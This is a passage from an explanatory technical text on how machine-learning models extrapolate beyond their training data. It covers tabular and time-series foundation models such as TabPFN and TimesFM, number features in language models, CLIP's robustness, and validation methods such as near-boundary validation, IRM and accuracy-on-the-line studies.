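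TimesFM could not have reached its 8.9% error with no added features by copying a repetition from the data, because its context covered just one full period. When Aguilar and colleagues supplied values of T₉ instead of the sine, the forecast had an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against T₉. The two functions are nearly identical on W, so almost any forecaster would produce similar forecasts for both, but not every forecaster would continue the values as a sine. TabPFN, given the same values, matched neither function. The tendency to forecast a wave must therefore come from TimesFM's weights, presumably because so many of its training series rise and fall in cycles. This assumption suits web searches but not a polynomial. One pair of functions can't show how general the tendency is.

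Real data show how much the input format can matter. Aguilar and colleagues also had TabPFN predict the orbital periods in their exoplanet data:

| Features | Error on W | Error beyond W |
|---|---|---|
| distance, mass | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| log distance, mass | 4.4% | 20.8% |
| distance, log mass | 4.4% | 7,188.4% |
| log distance, log mass | 4.3% | 27.6% |

The errors on W are nearly identical, but those beyond it differ by a factor of more than 300. The features from Kepler's law gave OLS an error of only 3.8%, but they were not the best features for this model. The third row also shows that TabPFN can predict values far outside the range of its training labels, since an error of 7,188% requires predictions that average more than 70 times the true periods.

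Aguilar and colleagues ran TabPFN through its cloud service. TabPFN's developers have released several versions with different priors, so these figures may not hold for every version.

### Turning a time series into a table

Hoo and colleagues built a forecaster, TabPFN-TS, by changing only the input format. Each moment becomes a row, the recorded value is its label, and future moments are the queries. The features come from three sources:

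- A running index counts the time steps from 0.
- Calendar features give the sine and cosine of eight cycles, from the second of the minute to the month of the year, plus the year as an ordinary number.
- Automatic seasonal features give the sine and cosine of the strongest cycles in the series itself. To find them, the method subtracts a straight line, applies a Fourier transform and picks the highest peaks. This can pick up cycles that the calendar misses, such as tides.

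A small experiment shows why each cycle needs both a sine and a cosine. Hoo and colleagues asked TabPFN to forecast sin(nt) for n from 1 to 24. With sin t as the only feature, it recovered the waves with odd n and failed on those with even n. The reason is that t and π − t have the same sine, so the model cannot distinguish them, while the target satisfies

sin(n(π − t)) = sin(nt) for odd n, and −sin(nt) for even n.

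For example, sin t is 0.5 at both 30° and 150°. The wave with n = 3 is 1 at both angles, so one prediction fits both. The wave with n = 2 is 0.87 at 30° and −0.87 at 150°, so the best single prediction is their average, zero. Adding cos t as an input distinguishes the two angles, because it is 0.87 at 30° and −0.87 at 150°. TabPFN then recovered the even waves too, though accuracy declined gradually as n rose. Hoo and colleagues think the model looks up known values at similar points of the cycle rather than working out a formula for the wave.

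On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, TabPFN-TS scored slightly below the leading time-series models and about the same as TimesFM-2.0, a later version of Google's model. TabPFN-TS has only 11 million parameters and was not pretrained on time series, but it was about 30 times slower than TimesFM-2.0. Its features alone don't explain its performance, because three kinds of boosted decision trees did worse with the same features. TabPFN-TS did best on 28 tasks from another benchmark, fev-bench, where useful variables such as holidays are known in advance. The other models could not use those variables directly, so this result reflects extra information as well as a better model.

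### What happens to trends

When TabPFN-TS was given 800 points of a linear or exponential rise, its predictions for the next 200 did not continue the rise beyond the values it had seen. A linear trend is a straight line in the running index, so OLS on that feature would have continued it. Adding a second variable with a linear trend hardly helped TabPFN-TS. Better features cannot remove this limitation, because it comes from the model class that pretraining produced.

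Changing the label map could help, as it does for decision trees. A user could subtract a fitted line from the series, forecast the remainder with TabPFN, and add the line back. TabPFN-TS already fits such a line, but uses it only to find the cycles and leaves the trend in the labels. Forecasting without the trend in the labels would rely on the user's assumption that the trend stays linear.

Another remedy is to change the pretraining. Potapczynski, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, trace several failures of TabPFN-TS to its indifference to the order of the rows. It gives recent values no special weight, for instance, and misses patterns such as a gradual build-up of demand before a promotion. Their successor, ApolloPFN, has an architecture that encodes order. It learns from synthetic series in which the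 queries always come after the context. Each series starts from a signal

v(t) = α₁ sin(φ₁t) + α₂ cos(φ₂t),

with random sizes α and frequencies φ, which then passes through a random graph of small neural networks. ApolloPFN outperformed existing forecasters on several collections with extra variables, including retail sales and electricity prices.

This prior is better suited to forecasting, but its starting signal never exceeds |α₁| + |α₂| in size, so a long rise in the synthetic data is normally part of a slow wave that will eventually turn down. A model that learned this prior perfectly would continue a trend for a while and then predict that it levels off or reverses. That may suit tourist numbers better than compound interest, which keeps growing.

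Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) changed the synthetic tables in a similar way. It added processes that unfold over time and tasks whose queries lie outside the distribution of the context, with the stated aim of moving from interpolation to extrapolation. As an illustration, the paper shows the new model continuing a simple function beyond its data. A version specialised for time series came second on fev-bench.

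Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the next general model, released in September, beat that specialised version on fev-bench without any fine-tuning on time series. The fev-bench score averages many forecasting tasks, so it doesn't isolate performance on trends. On BeyondArena, a benchmark of ordinary tables, TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but tuned ensembles of MLPs still did better on tables whose test rows came later in time than the training rows. The gap closed when Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows.

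TabPFN-3.5 also moves part of the feature map into the network. It encodes each number as a standardised value, as sines and cosines at learned frequencies, and as a rank among the training values in its column. Ranks are the same for x and log x, so the user's choice between them doesn't affect this part of the encoding. But ranks don't measure distance beyond the data. If the training values are 1, 2, 4 and 8, then 20 and 2,000 both rank above all of them, and only the other two encodings can distinguish them. The learned frequencies help separate close values, but they come from pretraining, so they may not match the period of a particular series.

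Two further tests suggest that new outputs and new inputs cause different difficulties. *TabularMath* (2026) generated tables from exact rules and held out the rows with the highest 20% of outputs. Most of these rows had inputs within the training range. TabPFN v2.5 reached a median R² of 0.76, although it missed the exact answers. Predictions that never exceeded the training outputs could hardly have scored above zero, so the model did exceed them. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) used noiseless samples of a swing that gradually loses height and tested predictions for later times. Because the swing only gets smaller, all the future values lie within the range of the past ones, and only the times are new. The tabular models failed to continue the motion. Predicting beyond the largest known label seems easier for them when the inputs are familiar.

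### Number features in language models

Pretraining can also supply a feature map that nobody designed. In 2024 Tianyi Zhou, Deqing Fu, Vatsal Sharan and Robin Jia found that when a version of GPT-2 adds numbers, its internal activity represents them partly as waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Waves with long periods give the approximate size of the answer, and those with short periods give its remainder when divided by the period, such as whether it is odd or even.

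In 47 + 38, the last digits are 7 and 8. On a circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°, so these digits lie at 252° and 288°. The two angles add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, which represents 5. If the slow waves place the answer between 81 and 89, it must be 85, the only number in that range ending in 5.

The features came from pretraining. When Zhou's team trained the same kind of network on addition from scratch, it used only the slow waves and was less accurate. Giving an untrained network the number vectors from a pretrained one restored the accuracy. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a similar structure in three larger language models, which represent the numbers from 0 to 99 as a straight line combined with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. TabPFN-TS also combines a running index with cycles, but its designers added these features by hand.

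A circle works for the last digit of any number, however large, but the estimate of size still has to extend beyond the numbers the model has learned. Both studies used numbers short enough to be single tokens, so their findings don't explain how a model would add longer ones.

### Have image-text models seen it before?

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions. It can then classify a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, one version of CLIP and a standard network trained on ImageNet were both 76.2% accurate. On sketches of the same classes, the standard network's accuracy fell to 25.2%, while CLIP's fell only to 60.2%.

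In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues found that this robustness came mainly from the variety of CLIP's training images. They used CLIP's method to train models on several hundred thousand ImageNet pictures with their original captions. These models were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so learning from captions was not enough to produce the robustness.

That leaves open whether CLIP extrapolates to sketches or has seen many of them in training. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in 2023 with LAION, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. They removed the images that most resembled the test pictures, until the closest remaining ones were no more similar to the test pictures than the closest images in ImageNet. Models trained on the rest lost accuracy on some tests but stayed robust overall, so near-copies of the test pictures don't explain most of the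 robustness.

In a second study in 2024, Mayilvahanan and others reached a more sceptical conclusion. They removed whole styles, so that one training set contained only natural photographs and no drawings, paintings or other renditions. Models trained on it did much worse on renditions. The two results are compatible because the first experiment removed close matches but left many other sketches in the data. Much of CLIP's advantage seems to come from having seen the style, even if it had never seen a similar picture. In the terms used here, pretraining enlarges the window and improves coverage.

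In OpenAI's own tests, CLIP recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection on which a linear classifier trained on raw pixels does better. When OpenAI searched CLIP's training data, it found almost no images that looked like those digits.

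## How to choose and test the assumptions

Modellers usually choose between candidate features, labels or model classes by *cross-validation*. In the five-fold version, they split the training data at random into five parts, fit each candidate to four of them and measure its error on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set, then keep the candidate with the lowest average error. Every test point comes from the training window W, so cross-validation measures how well a candidate interpolates.

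### What cross-validation rewards

Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among four sets of features for fitting the sine with OLS. They drew 200 points from [−π, 0], half a wave, and added noise of 0.01. In 300 trials, cross-validation chose the sine and cosine 244 times (81.3%), the powers of x up to x⁷ 37 times, and the powers up to x⁹ 19 times. It never chose x alone, which fits half a wave badly.

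The 81.3% success rate probably has more to do with the number of weights than with the shape of the curve. On half a wave, the best polynomial of degree 7 stays within about 7 millionths of the sine. That is over a thousand times smaller than the noise, so 200 points aren't enough to tell the two apart. But the sine and cosine need fewer weights, and each extra weight lets OLS fit more of the noise. This would also explain why the success rate stayed near 80% when Aguilar and colleagues varied the noise from 0.001 to 1.

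If the data had come from that polynomial instead, they would have looked almost the same within the window, which limits how well any test on them could identify their source. Cross-validation would still have chosen the sine and cosine, wrongly, about 81% of the time.

### A strip just past the training data

*Near-boundary validation* fits each candidate to the data from W, then scores it on a strip of data just past the edge. To see how wide the strip should be, suppose that W ends at b and that two candidates differ by at least r·u at a distance u past b. Over a strip of width δ, the average squared gap between them is at least

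(1/δ) ∫₀^δ r²u² du = r²δ²/3,

so the root mean square gap is at least rδ/√3. If the candidates differ by ε inside the window, the gap in the strip is sure to match that once

δ ≥ √3·ε/r.

With ε = 0.05 and r = 0.5, the strip must be 0.17 wide. If it contains 100 points with noise of σ = 0.1, then t = √100 × 0.05/0.1 = 5. The best test between the two candidates is right with probability Φ(2.5), or about 99%.

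At this width, however, a point in the strip may be no more informative than one in the window, because the gap is 0.05 in both. Doubling the strip's width doubles the guaranteed gap, so 25 points are then enough for the same t.

In the sine experiment, near-boundary validation chose the right features in all 300 trials. The strip was very wide, though: it ran from 0 to π, the same width as the training window, and contained 100 points. Aguilar and colleagues then tried narrower strips. For their polynomials the formula gave a width of about 0.017, which turned out to be far too narrow:

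| Width of strip | Share of training window | Correct choices, 25 points | Correct choices, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 68% | 66% |
| 0.08 | 2.5% | 69% | 78% |
| 0.16 | 5.1% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.32 | 10.2% | 94% | 97% |
| 0.64 | 20.4% | 99% | 99% |

The strip had to cover about 5% of the training window before it did better than cross-validation. The value of t was a good predictor of whether it would. Across 144 combinations of width, number of points and noise, the strip beat cross-validation in all 71 with t of at least 6, and in only 4 of the other 73.

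The 99% in the worked example is a best case, because it assumes that the modeller knows both formulas exactly and uses the best possible test. Aguilar and colleagues had to fit four candidates to noisy data before choosing between them by relative error. With t between 4 and 8, they chose correctly about 83% of the time.

The method's main drawback is that it needs data from outside the training window. A modeller who has none can shrink the window by holding back the edge of the existing data, such as the last few months of a sales record. The candidates need to predict the held-back data without having been fitted to it. Pooling all 300 points of the sine experiment and cross-validating at random would probably have helped little, because a polynomial of degree 7 refitted to the whole wave stays within about 0.00025 of the sine.

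The method also fails if the candidates perform differently only beyond the strip. Sine features with a slightly wrong frequency can do well on a short strip but drift out of step with the true function over many periods. And if every candidate is wrong, the one that does best on the strip may not do best far away, as happened with the GELU network's fit to x².

### The residual of a sparse regression

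Scoring many feature maps this way is slow if each one requires training a network. Aguilar and colleagues propose a faster check based on SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), a method Steven Brunton and colleagues published in 2016. SINDy starts with a library of terms, such as the features, their squares and their products. It fits all of them by least squares, deletes the terms with small weights, and refits until the list stops changing. If the features suit the process, a few terms should be enough, and the fit should still hold beyond W. The score is the fit's squared error beyond W, relative to the size of the target.

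Aguilar and colleagues computed this residual for 35 pairs of a function and a feature map. It was below 0.0001 for every map they had labelled right and at least 0.096 for every map they had labelled wrong, so it separated the two groups perfectly. The rank correlation between the residual and the label "wrong" was only 0.82 because the label has just two values. With 12 right maps and 23 wrong ones, perfect separation gives a correlation of 0.82.

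The perfect separation is less impressive than it looks, because the data had no noise and the right maps were those whose library contained the exact function, so a residual near zero follows from algebra. For tanh(5 sin x cos 2x), which none of the libraries contained, the residuals ranged from 0.19 to 1, and Aguilar and colleagues say that the method can't rank the maps in such cases. The margin was also narrower on real exoplanets, with a residual of 0.012 for the logarithms of distance and stellar mass and 0.037 when the star's temperature replaced its mass.

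A more serious limitation is that computing the residual requires the true outputs beyond W. The residual inside W is no substitute, since for the sine with a quadratic library it was below 0.0001 inside the window and 54 outside. The diagnostic therefore measures a failure to extrapolate but can't predict one from the training data. Anyone who has the outputs could also score the candidates on them directly. SINDy's advantage is speed, as all 35 fits together took less than a second. A modeller could use it on a near-boundary strip to screen many maps, then train networks on the best few.

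### Several training environments

Another way to test assumptions is to compare data from several hospitals or regions, because a relationship that differs between them is unlikely to hold in a new one. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues based *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) on this idea. IRM looks for features for which the same final predictor is best in every hospital or region.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes how a model may label any animal on grass a cow if most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand. Suppose the background identifies the animal correctly in 90% of photographs from one region and 80% from another, while body shape does so in 75% from both. Ordinary training on an equal mixture favours the background, which is right 85% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) favours shape,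 because the background's reliability differs between the regions. In a third region where the background is right only 10% of the time, shape would still be right 75% of the time.

The practical version of IRM minimises

Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ Σₑ (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²,

where Rₑ is the training error in environment e, w rescales the outputs of the network f, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero if no environment would benefit from a small increase or decrease in the scale of the outputs.

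Aguilar and colleagues note that data from several environments can supply information that would have to come from a structural assumption if there were only one training window. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) still assumes that whatever stayed constant across the training environments will stay constant in new ones. If cows stand on grass equally often in both training regions, nothing in the data shows that the background is an unreliable cue.

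IRM's record on benchmarks is poor. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a suite that compared 14 algorithms on seven image datasets under the same conditions. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the comparison showed that most previously reported gains came from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues also note in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) that most existing methods did not outperform simple baselines.

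PACS, one of DomainBed's datasets, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists an average accuracy of 81.1% for IRM and 83.8% for ordinary training. The difference was larger on sketches, where IRM scored 71.1% and ordinary training scored 77.1%. Several newer methods in the same comparison beat ordinary training, with averages of up to 87.3%.

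### Bounds known in advance

A modeller may have no data beyond the window but still know roughly where the answer must lie. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (Hay and Sharon, 2026) uses such knowledge to correct a finished model. Its *anchor* is a function whose root mean square distance from the true function is guaranteed to be at most δ over the region of interest, unlike the anchors in the transductive method, which are single training examples. A coarse physical simulation or an older model might serve as an anchor.

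If the model's prediction g lies further than δ from the anchor a, the method moves it towards the anchor until the distance is exactly δ:

h = a + δ·(g − a)/‖g − a‖.

This correction can't increase the error. The functions within δ of the anchor form a ball that contains the true function, and moving a forecast from outside the ball to the nearest point in it brings the forecast closer to every point inside. Hay and Sharon also prove that moving the forecast a distance Δ reduces the error by at least Δ·√(Δ/(δ + Δ)) and at most Δ. For example, if the anchor is a simulation accurate to within 20 units and a network's forecast is 80 units from it, the correction moves the forecast by 60 units and reduces the error by between 52 and 60 units.

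The guarantee depends entirely on δ. If the simulation was wrong by 80 units and the network was right, the same correction would introduce an error of 60. An overly large δ is safer but leaves most predictions unchanged.

When δ isn't known from outside knowledge, Hay and Sharon calculate it by multiplying the error inside the window by the largest factor by which that error could grow. This factor depends on the features: for extrapolation from [−π, π] to [π, 3π], it is 1 if the only unknown is the weight on sin x, and about 24,000 if it is the weight on x⁹. Hay and Sharon also offer a less cautious version that treats the direction of the error as random and gives a smaller δ, which holds with a chosen probability.

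Both calculations assume that the true function is a weighted sum of the chosen features, so they can't test that assumption. They can show how dangerous extrapolating with those features would be if the assumption were true. Only an anchor from an outside source, such as a physical law, adds information about whether it is true.

### When accuracy on the window is a good guide

The strongest evidence that in-distribution accuracy does predict OOD accuracy comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's OOD accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. On many datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line:

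| Training data | OOD test data | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | worst-performing region, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
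| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was usually lower than in-distribution accuracy but could be predicted from it. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour methods and modern neural networks followed the same line relating the two accuracies, and changing the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along that line. In these tests, the model class seems to have affected OOD accuracy mainly through in-distribution accuracy, which suggests that ordinary validation can sometimes help to choose a model.

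The lines are straight because Miller and colleagues plotted Φ⁻¹ of each accuracy instead of the accuracy itself. They explain the pattern with a simple model in which two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift moves the clouds in a random direction, changes the distance between them by a factor α and changes their spread by a factor γ. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to whatever direction a classifier uses, so the random movement hardly affects it. What remains is

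Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy).

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy drops to about 87.5% and one with 90% drops to about 81.5%, so the first is still more accurate.

The explanation assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned and that the clouds keep their shape. Miller and colleagues tested the second assumption by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, but only 0.44 when the noise was independent in every pixel.

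Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images, was the clearest exception. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it, which fits the evidence that differences in staining cause much of the problem.

### Do the benchmarks create the pattern?

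Since 2024, several researchers have argued that the strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy reflects the choice of benchmarks. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) argues that a benchmark reliably tests robustness if correlations without a causal basis reverse or become much weaker in the test data. In-distribution and OOD accuracy do not have a strong positive correlation on benchmarks with such a reversal.

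Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues extend the argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) and conclude that most popular benchmarks contain no such harmful shift. If cows also stand on grass in the test photographs, a model that relies on grass does well, and a method that ignores grass only loses accuracy. This may explain part of IRM's poor record. The 2026 conference version recommends looking for data with natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

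These benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model relies on accidental correlations. But if they represent the changes a user will actually encounter, the line is still useful to that user, even if the model relies on grass.

Training can also reverse the pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better OOD when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. The same reversal occurred on satellite images, but disappeared when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. The features were the same in both cases, so this is another effect of the training procedure.

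Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched existing benchmarks for the OOD examples on which models with better in-distribution accuracy did worse. In a collection of chest X-rays, the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over the whole OOD set but −0.60 in a subset containing 77% of the images. The largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation made up about 40% of the images from one Camelyon17 hospital, but only 6% of those in PACS.

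A search for a negative correlation may well find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used some models to choose the examples and others to measure the correlation. For the X-rays, the correlation became weaker but stayed negative even when the two groups contained different families of networks. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the selected images were not simply the hardest ones.

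It is less clear what the selected examples have in common. Among the X-rays, one category of lung-lining conditions was only modestly more common in the subset than in the whole set (68% against 61%). Automatic descriptions of the other image collections were inconsistent. The search also needs OOD labels, so a hospital couldn't use it to identify the patients at risk before collecting outcomes for them.

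Both findings can hold because overall accuracy is an average. Suppose that one model has an in-distribution accuracy of 90% and another has 95%. The second model scores higher than the first on three quarters of the new images (88% against 80%) but lower on the remaining quarter (50% against 60%). Its overall accuracy on the new images is still higher, at 78.5% against 75%. The second model is therefore the better choice for average performance, but the first is better if the priority is accuracy on that remaining quarter.

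The kind of shift matters too. A new collection of photographs made the same way probably contains few images unlike anything in the training data, so a model that interpolates well should do well on it. But in the sine and exoplanet experiments, every test input lay outside the training range. Some models had almost identical errors on the window but very different errors on the test inputs, so error on the window could not predict which of them would extrapolate better.
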